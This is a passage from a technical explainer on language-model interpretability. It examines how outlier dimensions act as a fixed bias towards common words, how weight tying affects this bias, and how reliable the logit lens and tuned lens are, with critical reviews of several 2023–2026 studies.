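Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. But this is a weak control, because random coordinates are usually much smaller than rogue dimensions, so zeroing them changes the state less. Moving the state the same distance in a random direction would be a fairer comparison.

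Across the 50,000 passages, Pythia-12B's top predictions included 7,504 different tokens. That number rose to 11,116 without the model's 36 outlier dimensions. It fell to 195 with only those 36, and the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages. The outlier dimensions evidently push the model towards a small set of common words.

The mechanism is simple. Coordinate k of the final state adds h_k w_kj to the logit of token j, where w_kj is the corresponding entry in W_U. If h_k is close to the same value a_k in every context, the outlier dimensions together add

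b_j ≈ Σ_k a_k w_kj

which is a fixed number for each token. The formula z = hW_U has no bias term, and this sum supplies one. Macocco and colleagues found that the entries of W_U for outlier dimensions often correlate strongly with word frequency, positively or negatively, while those for other coordinates mostly don't. With suitable signs in h, common words get a higher b_j.

This bias persists even when a common word would be wrong. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", the outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as they add to common words when a common word is the top prediction. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 148. The model still predicts "States" because the other 5,084 coordinates add even more to its logit.

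One missing experiment is to set the outlier dimensions to their averages, as Sun and colleagues did with massive activations. If these dimensions act as a fixed bias, accuracy should barely change. A large drop would mean the variation between contexts also matters.

Several fixed parameters increase these coordinates. Macocco and colleagues looked for unusually large entries in the main output directions of Pythia-12B's last MLP and in the gains and biases of its final LayerNorm. In the MLP's second-strongest output direction, 25 of the 43 large entries were in outlier dimensions, as were 16 of the 52 large LayerNorm gains and 20 of the 39 large biases. All these overlaps are far greater than chance. In Llama 3 8B and OPT-13B, only the MLP seemed to contribute.

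At step 500 of training, Pythia-12B already overpredicted common words like "the" and "of", although it had only one outlier dimension and removing it did not affect accuracy. By step 4,000 it had 38, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drop grew to 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 at the end of training. The model apparently moved an existing bias into a few coordinates, which may have freed the others to represent context.

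StableLM 12B is an exception among the untied models. Removing its outlier dimensions cut accuracy by 19 points, but it also reduced the number of different predicted tokens from 8,029 to 1,821, so these dimensions don't seem to simply favor common words.

Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted more common tokens after they removed its large coordinates. Macocco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in model type and criteria. It may matter even more that Puccetti and colleagues removed the coordinates in every layer. That disrupts attention, and a model that can't use context properly must rely mostly on word frequency. Changing only the final state leaves the earlier computation intact.

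### The two tied models

OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the only tied models of the eight, are also the only two whose accuracy hardly depends on the outlier dimensions. They lost 0.2 and 0.4 points, while the untied models lost between 4.7 and 19.2. Having fewer outlier dimensions doesn't fully explain this, since Llama 3 8B has only 12 and lost 7.4 points. Size doesn't explain it either, because the outlier coordinates are larger in the tied models. They average 29 standard deviations above the mean absolute value in OPT-13B and 17 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 9 to 12 in the other models.

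In the two tied models, OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions to a logit add up to nearly zero for both common and less common words, which agrees with the small loss of accuracy. A near-zero sum for common words alone would not show that these dimensions are irrelevant, because only differences between logits matter. In OLMo 2 13B, for instance, the contributions are negative for both groups but favour common words because they are less negative for them.

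Macocco and colleagues list which models tie their embeddings, but they don't discuss tying as an explanation. They leave it to future work to explain what made these models different. The abstract of the later conference version, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (November 2025), doesn't mention tying either. The other experiments on extreme coordinates described above don't compare tied models with untied ones.

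Tying could plausibly produce the pattern. In a tied model, w_kj is also coordinate k of token j's input vector, so a bias towards common words also changes those words' input vectors. The first layers would have to compensate, so training might store the bias elsewhere.

However, a rough calculation suggests that the harm needn't be large. Suppose 36 coordinates of the final state are always 10, and the model needs to add 5 to the logit of "the". The token's vector then needs an entry of only 0.014 in each of those coordinates, because 36 × 10 × 0.014 ≈ 5. Together, these entries have length 0.08, which is small if the whole vector has length 1. The first layer could probably learn to ignore such a change. The explanation works only if the final-state values are much smaller or if a small change to the input is harmful for some reason.

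The tied models do favour common words in some other way. Macocco and colleagues plotted how often each token was predicted against how common it was, on logarithmic scales. With all dimensions intact, OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B had slopes of 1.34 and 1.30, within the untied models' range of 1.22 to 1.35. Removing the outlier dimensions barely changed these two slopes. The frequency bias in these two models must therefore lie in less extreme coordinates, perhaps along a direction that isn't aligned with any single coordinate.

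GPT-2 provides limited support for the pattern. Its input and output embeddings are tied, and the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity in its final layer have little effect on its predictions. But BERT's embeddings are tied too, and its dominant coordinates affect its predictions more. Timkey and van Schijndel also selected coordinates by their contribution to cosine similarity, which is a different criterion.

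If tying made no difference, the chance that the two tied models would have the two smallest losses is 1 in 28. That would be mildly interesting if it had been predicted in advance, but the pattern was noticed afterwards in a table with many other properties. The two tied models also differ from the rest in other ways. OPT-13B is the only one that uses ReLU, and Gemma-2-9B is the only one that uses GeGLU and has by far the largest vocabulary.

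Gemma-2-9B is also the only distilled model, meaning it learned from a larger model's predictions. Distillation may affect extreme coordinates. *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (2025) found that these coordinates contributed more to performance than others, and that giving them extra weight during distillation improved the smaller model. The contrast with untied models is also imperfect, since StableLM 12B is untied but lacks the usual frequency mechanism.

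It isn't clear what the outlier dimensions do in the tied models. Macocco and colleagues suggest that they may resemble the massive activations behind attention sinks. If so, they would have to be left over from earlier layers, because no attention layer follows the final state. This is possible because in these two models, unlike the others, the last layer doesn't have many more outlier dimensions than the layers before it. The outlier dimensions could also affect confidence through the final normalization. Setting coordinates of h to zero after the normalization would not reveal this effect, because h has already been divided by a value that depends on those coordinates.

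### A training run that would test the explanation

A cheap first check would be to apply the 1% criterion to the tied OLMo-1B and the later untied version that Lopardo and colleagues compared. Their training data differ, so a proper test needs new models with the same layers, data order and settings. Four versions would separate the main possibilities:

| Version | Logits | What the hypothesis predicts |
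|---|---|---|
| Untied | hW_U | Outlier dimensions favour common words |
| Tied | hW_Eᵀ | They have little effect on the logits |
| Untied with an output bias | hW_U + b | They have less effect, because b can favour common words |
| Tied with an output bias | hW_Eᵀ + b | They have little effect |

Here b is a list of V learned numbers, one per token. Each version would need at least three runs with different random starting values. The runs could be fairly short if smaller models behave like Pythia-12B, where the effect on accuracy was already clear at step 16,000. All versions would use the same activation function and vocabulary, and none would use distillation.

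The analysis should set the outlier dimensions to zero and, in a separate test, to their averages, and measure how much they contribute to differences between logits. It should also search W_U for the direction that best predicts word frequency, even if that direction doesn't align with a single coordinate. If the tied model has an equally strong frequency bias along such a direction, tying changes where the model stores the bias without changing how much the model uses it.

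A difference between the tied and untied models would still not show that the input side is responsible. To test this, a fifth version could keep the tied table but let each token enter as e_j + s_j m, where m is one learned vector and s_j is a learned number for each token. The model could then cancel a frequency component on the input side without changing the output. If outlier dimensions that favour common words reappear in this version, tying probably suppressed them because they harmed the input vectors. If they don't, but the untied model still has them, tying must act in some other way, perhaps through the combined gradient on the shared table.

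## How well intermediate layers can be read in vocabulary terms

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to earlier states to see which tokens a prediction seems to be moving towards. In some tied models, but not all, it ranks the input token highly just because the state still contains that token's embedding. Lopardo and colleagues argue that tying also makes early states harder to read, but some of their measurements are higher than a properly trained lens should produce.

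### The logit lens

After layer ℓ, the remaining layers still have updates to add, so the model's logits are

z = norm(x_ℓ + u_ℓ₊₁ + … + u_L) W_U

where norm is the final normalization. Setting all the later updates to zero gives the logit lens:

logit lens at layer ℓ = norm(x_ℓ) W_U

Nothing here needs training, and at the last layer the formula gives the model's real output. In the first toy model, "cat" entered as (1, 2), and the two layers moved the stream to (3, −1) and then (7, 1). The logit lens turns these three states into probabilities:

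| State | the | cat | sat | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, (1, 2) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| After layer 1, (3, −1) | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| After layer 2, (7, 1) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The second layer works on the vector (3, −1) and never computes the probabilities in the middle row, so it is misleading to describe the model as predicting "mat" first, then either "cat" or "sat", and finally "sat".

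The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, which also discusses why it works. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, but the logit lens would then produce nonsense. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 doesn't do this because each layer adds to the stream, which keeps the coordinates the same by default, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

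In the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, the top tokens typically started as nonsense or simple guesses and improved in later layers. After "GPT-3, an", for example, the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". The model's final top choice often ranked near the top by the middle layers.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens replaces the updates from the layers it skips with zero, which is an arbitrary choice. In the toy model, the two updates add up to (6, −1). If their sum were roughly the same in every context, adding a constant would correct the logit lens on the embedding. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the zero with a learned constant b_ℓ.

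A constant isn't enough if layers also represent the same information along different directions. Belrose and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia 12B. Two rogue dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation between states from then on. Even without them, the pattern of variation drifts steadily from layer to layer. So they added a d × d matrix A_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = norm(x_ℓA_ℓ + b_ℓ) W_U

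They call A_ℓ and b_ℓ together a translator. Training adjusts only the translator, to bring the lens's probabilities q close to the model's final probabilities p. The loss is the KL divergence from the final output to the lens:

D(p‖q) = Σ_j p_j log₂(p_j / q_j)

The divergence is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the lens assigns very low probability to a token that has high probability under the model. Every A_ℓ starts as the identity matrix, so training begins from the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

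*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens puts the correct next token first in a 12-layer model, measured on 204,800 tokens:

| State | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| After layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| After layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| After layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| After layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| After layer 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Translation helps most in the middle of this model. Even the tuned lens predicts the next token very poorly from the embedding. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that "the" makes up 4–5% of tokens in English Wikipedia, so always guessing "the" would probably do about as well as the tuned lens does there. The embedding identifies the current token, which should allow much better guesses, such as "York" after "New". Apparently, either an affine map can't turn the embedding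 into those guesses, or its training stopped before it learned to.

### What each kind of reading shows

A state is directly readable if the logit lens gives the model's final prediction, or something close to it. This shows that the prediction already lies along the directions that W_U uses. A failure is much weaker evidence, because the information may be in other directions. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers can overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

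If only the tuned lens gives the right answer, the state is readable after translation. It contains enough information to predict the model's output, but the prediction depends partly on what the translator learned. The training target limits how much the translator can add. The translator is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next token, so training does not reward it for finding information that the model ignores.

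Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close a state already was to giving the answer. A tuned lens estimates what the state will become after more processing. Neither lens is better in general, because they measure different things.

Researchers can also train a classifier, called a probe, on labels that come from outside the model. A successful probe shows that the information is in the state, even if it never affects a prediction. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared probes with tuned lenses in models that answer questions about images. They asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" and required a one-word answer. They then trained probes to recover details of the picture from different parts of the model. The results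 for Qwen3-VL-8B include:

| What the probe uses | Accuracy on the object's colour | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 2.00 |
| Final logits of the top two tokens | 14% | 1.78 |
| Tuned-lens logits of those two tokens at every layer | 62% | 1.13 |
| Tuned-lens logits of all "yes" and "no" variants at every layer | 84% | 0.74 |
| The best single layer's full state | 85% | 0.60 |

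Some questions named the object's colour, but none asked about the other objects. Even so, the scores for "yes" and "no" across the layers contained information about how many other objects there were. A token's scores across the layers therefore reflect more than growing or shrinking support for that token. Using the same number of final logits gave similar results (85% and an average error of 1.27), so this extra information isn't limited to intermediate layers.

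None of these readings shows that the model uses the information recovered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls the logit lens correlational for this reason. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on directions the model also uses. They searched for the directions in the state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. This is good evidence that the lens does rely on directions the model uses. But Pythia is untied, so the result may not hold for tied models, where the input embedding that remains in the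 state also lies along directions that W_U uses.

### Bias and repeated input tokens

The 2023 study by Belrose and colleagues documented some of the best-known failures of the logit lens. They first measured its bias by averaging the lens's probability for each token over a large sample of text, doing the same for the final output, and computing the KL divergence between the two averages. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though they left the model's last layer in place after the lens. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest models in one Pythia comparison, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had far less bias.

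The logit lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B can be explained without the model's tied embeddings. If the later layers add a vector m on average, the logit lens omits m·w_j from the logit of each token j, where w_j is the token's unembedding vector. This omission raises some tokens' logits and lowers others in every context, whether or not the model ties its embeddings. Gupta and colleagues found such a bias in Pythia-6.9B, which has untied embeddings. In its early layers, the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability.

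Tying has more to do with the other failure, in which the logit lens ranks the input token first. This often happens in more than half of the layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models. Belrose and colleagues illustrate it with the 560M version of BLOOM and don't mention tying as a cause.

Parameter counts show that both models are tied. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights:

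| Model | All layers | One table | Total with one table | Total with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 560M (24 layers, d = 1,024) | 302M | 257M | 559M | 816M |
| OPT-125M (12 layers, d = 768) | 85M | 39M | 124M | 162M |

Only the totals with one table match the models' names. (OPT's position vectors account for most of the missing million.)

In a tied model, each token usually scores highest against itself, so the logit lens returns the input token until the layers cancel or outweigh its embedding. In the toy model, giving "cat" the output column (1, 2) to match its embedding would raise its probability in the first row from 0.1% to 19%, though "mat" would still rank first. An untied model usually lacks this bias toward the input token because its input and output vectors for the same token are nearly perpendicular.

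This makes a tied model likely, but not certain, to repeat the input token. GPT-2 is also tied, yet nostalgebraist found that its early layers "almost never look like the input". Decoding the embedding gives the input token, but after one layer the top tokens are already different. This fits the finding that GPT-2 Small's first MLP replaces the original embedding. Tying explains why the input token starts at the top, and how long it stays there depends on the layers' updates. Gemma-2-2B's states resemble the input token through most of the layers, so it is closer to BLOOM and OPT-125M than to GPT-2.

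Even in GPT-2, the input token doesn't disappear completely. In later layers it often ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, much higher than an unrelated token would. In a text that used the word "plasma" twice, the first "plasma" kept an especially high rank, perhaps so that the model could copy the word later. In a tied model, storing a token's embedding and predicting that token again both raise the same logit, so the logit lens can't distinguish them.

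A fair test would compare tied and untied versions of BLOOM or OPT-125M trained on the same data. The explanation would be confirmed if repetition disappeared in the untied version. But repetition could also persist, because an untied model can learn output vectors that resemble its input vectors.

### Tied and untied models under the tuned lens

Lopardo and colleagues used the tuned lens to test whether tying affects the early layers. They trained a translator for every layer of three tied models and three untied ones, with the same number of steps for both models in a pair, and measured the remaining divergence from the final output. At the input layer, where the state is still the token embedding, they found:

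| Models (tied and untied) | Tied | Untied | log₂ V |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B and OLMo-1B-0724 | 9.2 bits | 7.0 bits | 15.6 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | 17 bits | 7 bits | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 25 bits | 12 bits | 17.2 |

The gaps narrow with depth, and for the last two pairs the curves begin to converge around layer 10. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that tying makes the first layer contribute less effectively to the residual stream.

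The last column shows why some of these values are suspicious. A lens that ignored the state and gave every token a probability of 1/V would have a divergence of

Σ_j p_j log₂(p_j V) = log₂ V − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy can't be negative, so the divergence is at most log₂ V. Qwen3's translators can produce this uniform guess exactly. With A_ℓ and b_ℓ set to zero, RMSNorm returns zero and every logit is equal. A translator that had reached its optimum on this loss could therefore not average 25 bits. GPT-Neo's LayerNorm adds a learned constant, so zeros don't give an exactly uniform output there, but a well-chosen b_ℓ should do at least about as well.

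A better guess that still ignores the state is to predict each token in proportion to how common it is. Its average divergence is the entropy of the token frequencies minus the average entropy of the model's predictions. For English text and vocabularies of this size, that is roughly 10 bits minus 3, or about 7. This rough estimate suggests that the lenses on the untied OLMo and Pythia embeddings were about as good as guessing from frequency alone, while the tied OLMo's lens and both Qwen3 lenses were worse. The translators for the untied Qwen3-8B may therefore have been undertrained as well.

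A mistake in the units wouldn't explain the high values, because the limits in nats are even lower, at 10.8 for GPT-Neo and 11.9 for Qwen3. The direction of the divergence might explain them. The limit holds for D(p‖q), the direction that Belrose and colleagues use. Lopardo and colleagues follow their method but describe only a divergence "between" the two distributions, which leaves the direction unclear. The reverse, D(q‖p), grows without bound when the lens favours tokens that the final output nearly rules out. If they measured that, the values are possible but harder to interpret.

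Undertraining could also affect tied models more than untied ones. Suppose the translators start from the identity, as in the original method. With gains of 1, the final normalization brings every state to length √d. In a tied model, an embedding of length 1 then gives its own token a logit of √d, which is about 51 when d is 2,560, as in Qwen3-4B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. Unrelated tokens have logits near zero, so the lens assigns almost all the next-token probability to the input token. The divergence from a typical final output would be about 70 bits.

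In an untied model, all the logits start close to zero, so the lens starts near a uniform distribution and its translator has much less to correct in the same number of steps. The real gains and vector lengths will change these numbers, but GPT-2 shows the same pattern. nostalgebraist capped the colour scale for the logit lens at 30 because the divergence at the embedding was much higher.

This would explain a large gap at the input layer without any harm to the model. It doesn't explain why the gap between GPT-Neo and Pythia grows from 10 to 15 bits before it narrows. But the logit lens also gives uninterpretable results for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, so the translators for its early layers were probably poorly initialized too. Qwen3's results give another reason for caution, because the divergence rises again in the last few layers, where it should be easiest to match the final output.

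The OLMo pair is the most credible because both of its values are well below the limit and the architectures are the same, although the training data differ. It would help to train the translators until their losses stop falling and to report a lens with only the constant b_ℓ as a baseline. If the tied model still had a higher divergence, the difference would be a property of its states.

Lower readability in the early layers wouldn't show that those layers work less well. The values at the input layer describe the embedding table, since no layer has acted yet. An early layer can also be useful without bringing the state closer to the output, for instance by preparing information for later attention heads. Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Only skipping the first did serious damage, although early states are the hardest to read.

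There is also little sign that tying harms the models' performance. Matched tied and untied models reached nearly the same loss in the small comparisons described earlier. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradient by five, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 35.7 to 36.6, and the benchmark results were mixed. Their experiment is weak evidence because the embedding table barely changed, but it doesn't suggest that the table's output role was limiting the early layers.

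Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that the higher divergence may not meaningfully harm the model, because later layers may compensate for it. This caveat seems better justified than their conclusion that the first layers of tied models are less effective.

### When predictions take shape

Other studies use the two lenses to find the depth at which a prediction appears, and the result depends a lot on the lens. Gupta and colleagues applied tuned lenses to the tied GPT2-XL and three untied models, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens in over 75% of cases, compared with about 33% in the final output. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early predictions. The other models showed a similar trend, so the trend doesn't seem to depend on tying. With the logit lens, by contrast, most early top tokens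 were outside the 1,000 most common.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine, but these guesses may come from the lens. Its translator is an affine map trained to match the model's final output, so it does best by predicting common tokens whenever the state contains little useful information. In that case, the result shows that an affine map can't extract much from early states, not that the model is guessing common tokens.

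They considered this objection and argued that an artifact of the lens would appear at every layer. A fallback to common words wouldn't, because later states contain enough information to make it unnecessary. They also retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common prediction in early layers. This makes it unlikely that the lens overlearned one frequent word, but it doesn't rule out the fallback, since the other common words kept their full weight.

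The same problem affects the finding that easy words appear early. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, both with 32 layers, words like "the" and "a" first reached the top around layer 5 on average when they were the final prediction. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. If the lens ranks common words highly by default, it will often match a common final prediction early by chance. Measuring when a token enters the top ranks for the last time reduces this problem, and the pattern was qualitatively the same.

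Multi-token facts are less affected by the frequency problem. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a three-token answer, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New" and "York" are in the text, the model needs little further computation to predict "City".

The study's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question with options A to D, and replaced its state at one layer with the state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The model still answered with one of the letters when the replacement was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late layer. So the model settles on the kind of answer partway through. The tuned lens located this transition well in three of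 the four models. It placed the transition too late in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral", which wasn't an option, stayed among the top tokens.

Predictions also seem to take longer to settle when the relevant information is hard to reach. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) measured how many layers passed between the correct answer first ranking first and staying there. The gap was longer when that information was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the start or end.

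Curth and colleagues applied the logit lens to GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models. The prompts were short stories about families that ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". In all of the models, the lens gave most of the probability to family words like "grandson" from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In some of the larger models, the right answer appeared several layers earlier for stories with fewer steps.

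In almost all the models, the probability of family words fell again in the last few layers. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first in up to 50% of the ten-step stories at intermediate layers, but in only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this is partly because they didn't use the chat format the model was trained on. A correct reading at a middle layer therefore doesn't mean the model will give that answer.

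The depth at which family words became readable differed between model families but was consistent within each one. The study doesn't discuss tying, but its Llama models include the tied 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 and the untied Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 also ties only its smaller models. If tying had a large effect on the depth at which an answer becomes readable, tied and untied models in the same family should have differed clearly. Because the tied and untied models also differ in size, the comparison could hide a modest effect.

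Training can greatly change the depth at which answers become readable, even when tying stays the same. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, the answers became readable at much earlier layers, especially in the larger models. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models also learned the task, but the answers became readable at about the same depth as before.

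## When shared embeddings help or mislead interpretability tools

Many interpretability tools describe a vector inside a model by listing the tokens that score highest against it. Weight tying seems to make these lists more reliable, because each token has only one vector. But tying doesn't determine which coordinates the middle layers use, and it makes it harder to tell whether a vector represents a token in the text or a token the model expects next.

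### Does a token's direction keep its meaning?

The argument that tying helps has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A tied model uses the same token directions at its input and its output.
2. Every layer adds its update to the same stream.
3. Therefore a token's direction has the same meaning at every depth.

Exact tying guarantees the shared directions, apart from the learned gains of the final normalization. Plain transformers also have a single additive stream. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because adding a vector can change the coordinates. If R is a rotation and a layer adds x(R − I) to the state x, the result is

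x + x(R − I) = xR

A later layer can rotate the state back in the same way, so the input and output share token directions even though the states in between are rotated. In the earlier two-token example, a quarter turn moves "New" from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The shared table gives this vector a score of 0 for "New" and 0.6 for "York". A logit lens would therefore list "York", even if the next layer uses (0, 1) only to identify the current token as "New".

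Something like this happens in a real tied model. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 Small architecture and fitted one fixed linear map to each layer. In the median layer, the map accounted for 74% of the length of the update, or about 55% of its squared length. A pure rotation accounted for 63% of the length. A vector added to the stream before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the output, compared with up to eight tenths for one added in the last third of the model. This is one small model with no untied counterpart, so the result can't show whether tying made directions more or less stable. But sharing the input and output embeddings clearly didn't keep the meaning of directions constant across the layers between them. The tuned-lens comparisons of tied and untied models also gave no sign that tying makes early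 layers easier to read.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, doesn't rely on the assumption. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it estimates how a small change to the state at layer ℓ changes the final states at the same and later positions, averaged over many prompts. Multiplying the state by this average matrix before applying the final normalization and W_U gives each layer its own set of token directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the resulting token lists were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, and noisy in earlier layers.

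### Pseudo-inverse tying

The strongest version of the case for tying asks for more than a shared table. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weight Tying*, want decoding to undo encoding, which ordinary tying doesn't guarantee. Their method, pseudo-inverse tying, builds both matrices from two parts:

W_E = ZT⁻¹ and W_U = TZᵀ

Z has one row per token and d columns. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so ZᵀZ = I. T is a symmetric d × d matrix with only positive eigenvalues, so it has an inverse. Multiplying the two tables gives

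W_UW_E = TZᵀZT⁻¹ = TT⁻¹ = I

The round trip from a state to token scores and back now returns exactly the original state.

The direct path from input to output uses the product in the other order:

W_EW_U = ZT⁻¹TZᵀ = ZZᵀ

This matrix is symmetric, so the direct path still can't represent word order and still tends to predict the current token. The layers have to do the same work as in an ordinary tied model, and the construction doesn't restrict which coordinates they use.

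Gu and colleagues compared the method with ordinary tying in models of 256 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some models started from random weights, and others continued training from an existing checkpoint. The table gives final training losses, including two smaller comparisons with recent models:

| Model | Start | Ordinary tying | Pseudo-inverse tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-like 0.3B | Random | 2.875 | 3.915 |
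| Llama-like 0.6B | Random | 3.599 | 4.027 |
| Llama-like 1.2B | Random | 2.907 | 4.174 |
| Cerebras-GPT 256M | Checkpoint | 2.311 | 2.304 |
| Cerebras-GPT 590M | Checkpoint | 3.523 | 3.714 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | Checkpoint | 3.025 | 2.821 |
| Granite 4 350M | Checkpoint | 3.482 | 2.760 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Checkpoint | 3.526 | 3.336 |

Pseudo-inverse tying performed much worse when models were trained from scratch, but usually better when training started from a checkpoint. Gu and colleagues attribute the worse performance from scratch to the method's constraint, which may be too rigid while a model is still forming its representations.

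The poor losses may come from freezing Z rather than from the inverse relation. By default, the method freezes Z after initialization and trains only T. In the 1.2B model, T has about 1.3 million trainable parameters, while an ordinary table has 51.2 million. When training starts from random weights, Z stays random and the model can only stretch and mix its columns. Any full-rank table can be written as ZT⁻¹, so the inverse relation alone doesn't rule out any useful input table.

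Freezing could also explain the gains in runs that start from a checkpoint, where Z comes from an already trained table. In Gu and colleagues' loss curves, the loss under ordinary tying rose at first, possibly because the training steps were too large for the trained table. A run with ordinary tying and a frozen table would separate the two explanations. The losses also don't fall steadily with model size, which is another reason to give single comparisons little weight.

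The results on downstream tasks add little evidence. After light fine-tuning, pseudo-inverse tying scored slightly higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons that started from a checkpoint and slightly lower in all 12 that started from scratch. But the two 1.2B models trained from scratch scored 31.0% and 30.4% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, when their training perplexities of 18 and 65 should have produced a larger difference.

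Gu and colleagues say that pseudo-inverse tying makes the logit lens more reliable, but they don't run a logit lens. They measure how well the input and output tables agree after removing any stretching from each. Pseudo-inverse tying scores zero error on these measures by construction. An exactly tied model should score zero too, since its two tables are the same matrix. Yet the reported errors for ordinary tying are above zero, reaching 0.49 on one measure, and Gu and colleagues don't explain why. Testing their claim would mean running a logit lens and a tuned lens on matched models, then changing the directions each lens relies on and checking whether the predictions change as expected.

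### What a shared table leaves unclear

Other tools face the same problem in different forms:

| Tool | What it uses in an untied model | What a shared table leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights as tokens | W_E for what early layers read, W_U for what late layers write | Whether a neuron responds to the current token or an expected one |
| Attributing logits to components | W_U | Whether a component argues against a token or clears away the input |
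| Comparing token vectors | W_E or W_U, depending on the question | Whether tokens are similar as inputs or as predictions |
| Finding under-trained tokens | Lengths of the rows of W_E | Whether a token is rare everywhere or only as a prediction |

### Reading weights as tokens

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) proposed reading all of a transformer's weights as lists of tokens. The work mostly used GPT-2 medium, which has tied embeddings. If an MLP neuron adds the vector v to the residual stream, the scores vW_U describe which tokens it promotes.

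The weights that a neuron uses to read the stream need an extra step. The neuron responds to the product of the state x and a column of weights k. If G is a matrix for which W_UG = I, then

xk = (xW_U)(Gk)

The first bracket contains the state's score for each token, and the second contains the neuron's weight for each token. The pseudo-inverse of W_U is an exact choice for G. Dar and colleagues used the transpose of W_U instead, because people read only the few highest entries, and those from the pseudo-inverse represented the vector poorly. Pseudo-inverse tying would make W_E an exact choice for G, but the highest entries could still represent the vector poorly, so the lists might not be useful.

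The evidence that the method works is mixed. After GPT-2 was fine-tuned on film reviews, the changes in its weights corresponded to words that express opinions about films. A film-review classifier transferred from one model to another through the vocabulary, without training, reached 70% accuracy in 30% of cases, on a test where guessing gives 50%. These results suggest that a token table can recover information from the weights, but they don't show that a particular neuron responds to the tokens on its list.

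Oskin tested that more directly by predicting the eight input tokens that would activate each neuron most and comparing them with the eight that did. Reading the weights through the vocabulary recovered 7% of the tokens, compared with 1.6% by chance. Oskin then replaced the embedding table with a separate one for each layer, made by placing every token in many contexts and averaging the states that reached the MLP. This recovered 58.9%. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the new table averages the kind of input that the neuron receives. But 7% is a poor result for a tied model, where the vocabulary should work best if sharing the input and output embeddings were enough to make the weights readable.

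In an untied model, it is natural to compare tokens with an early neuron's input weights using the embedding matrix W_E, and with a late neuron's output weights using the unembedding matrix W_U. A tied model uses the same matrix for both, but representing a token in the text is still different from predicting it. If "cat" is the token that best matches a neuron's input weights, the neuron might respond to "cat" in the text or to a state that is about to predict "cat".

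### Attributing logits to components

Direct logit attribution calculates how much each attention head or neuron adds to a token's score. With the final gains folded into W_U, a component that writes u contributes

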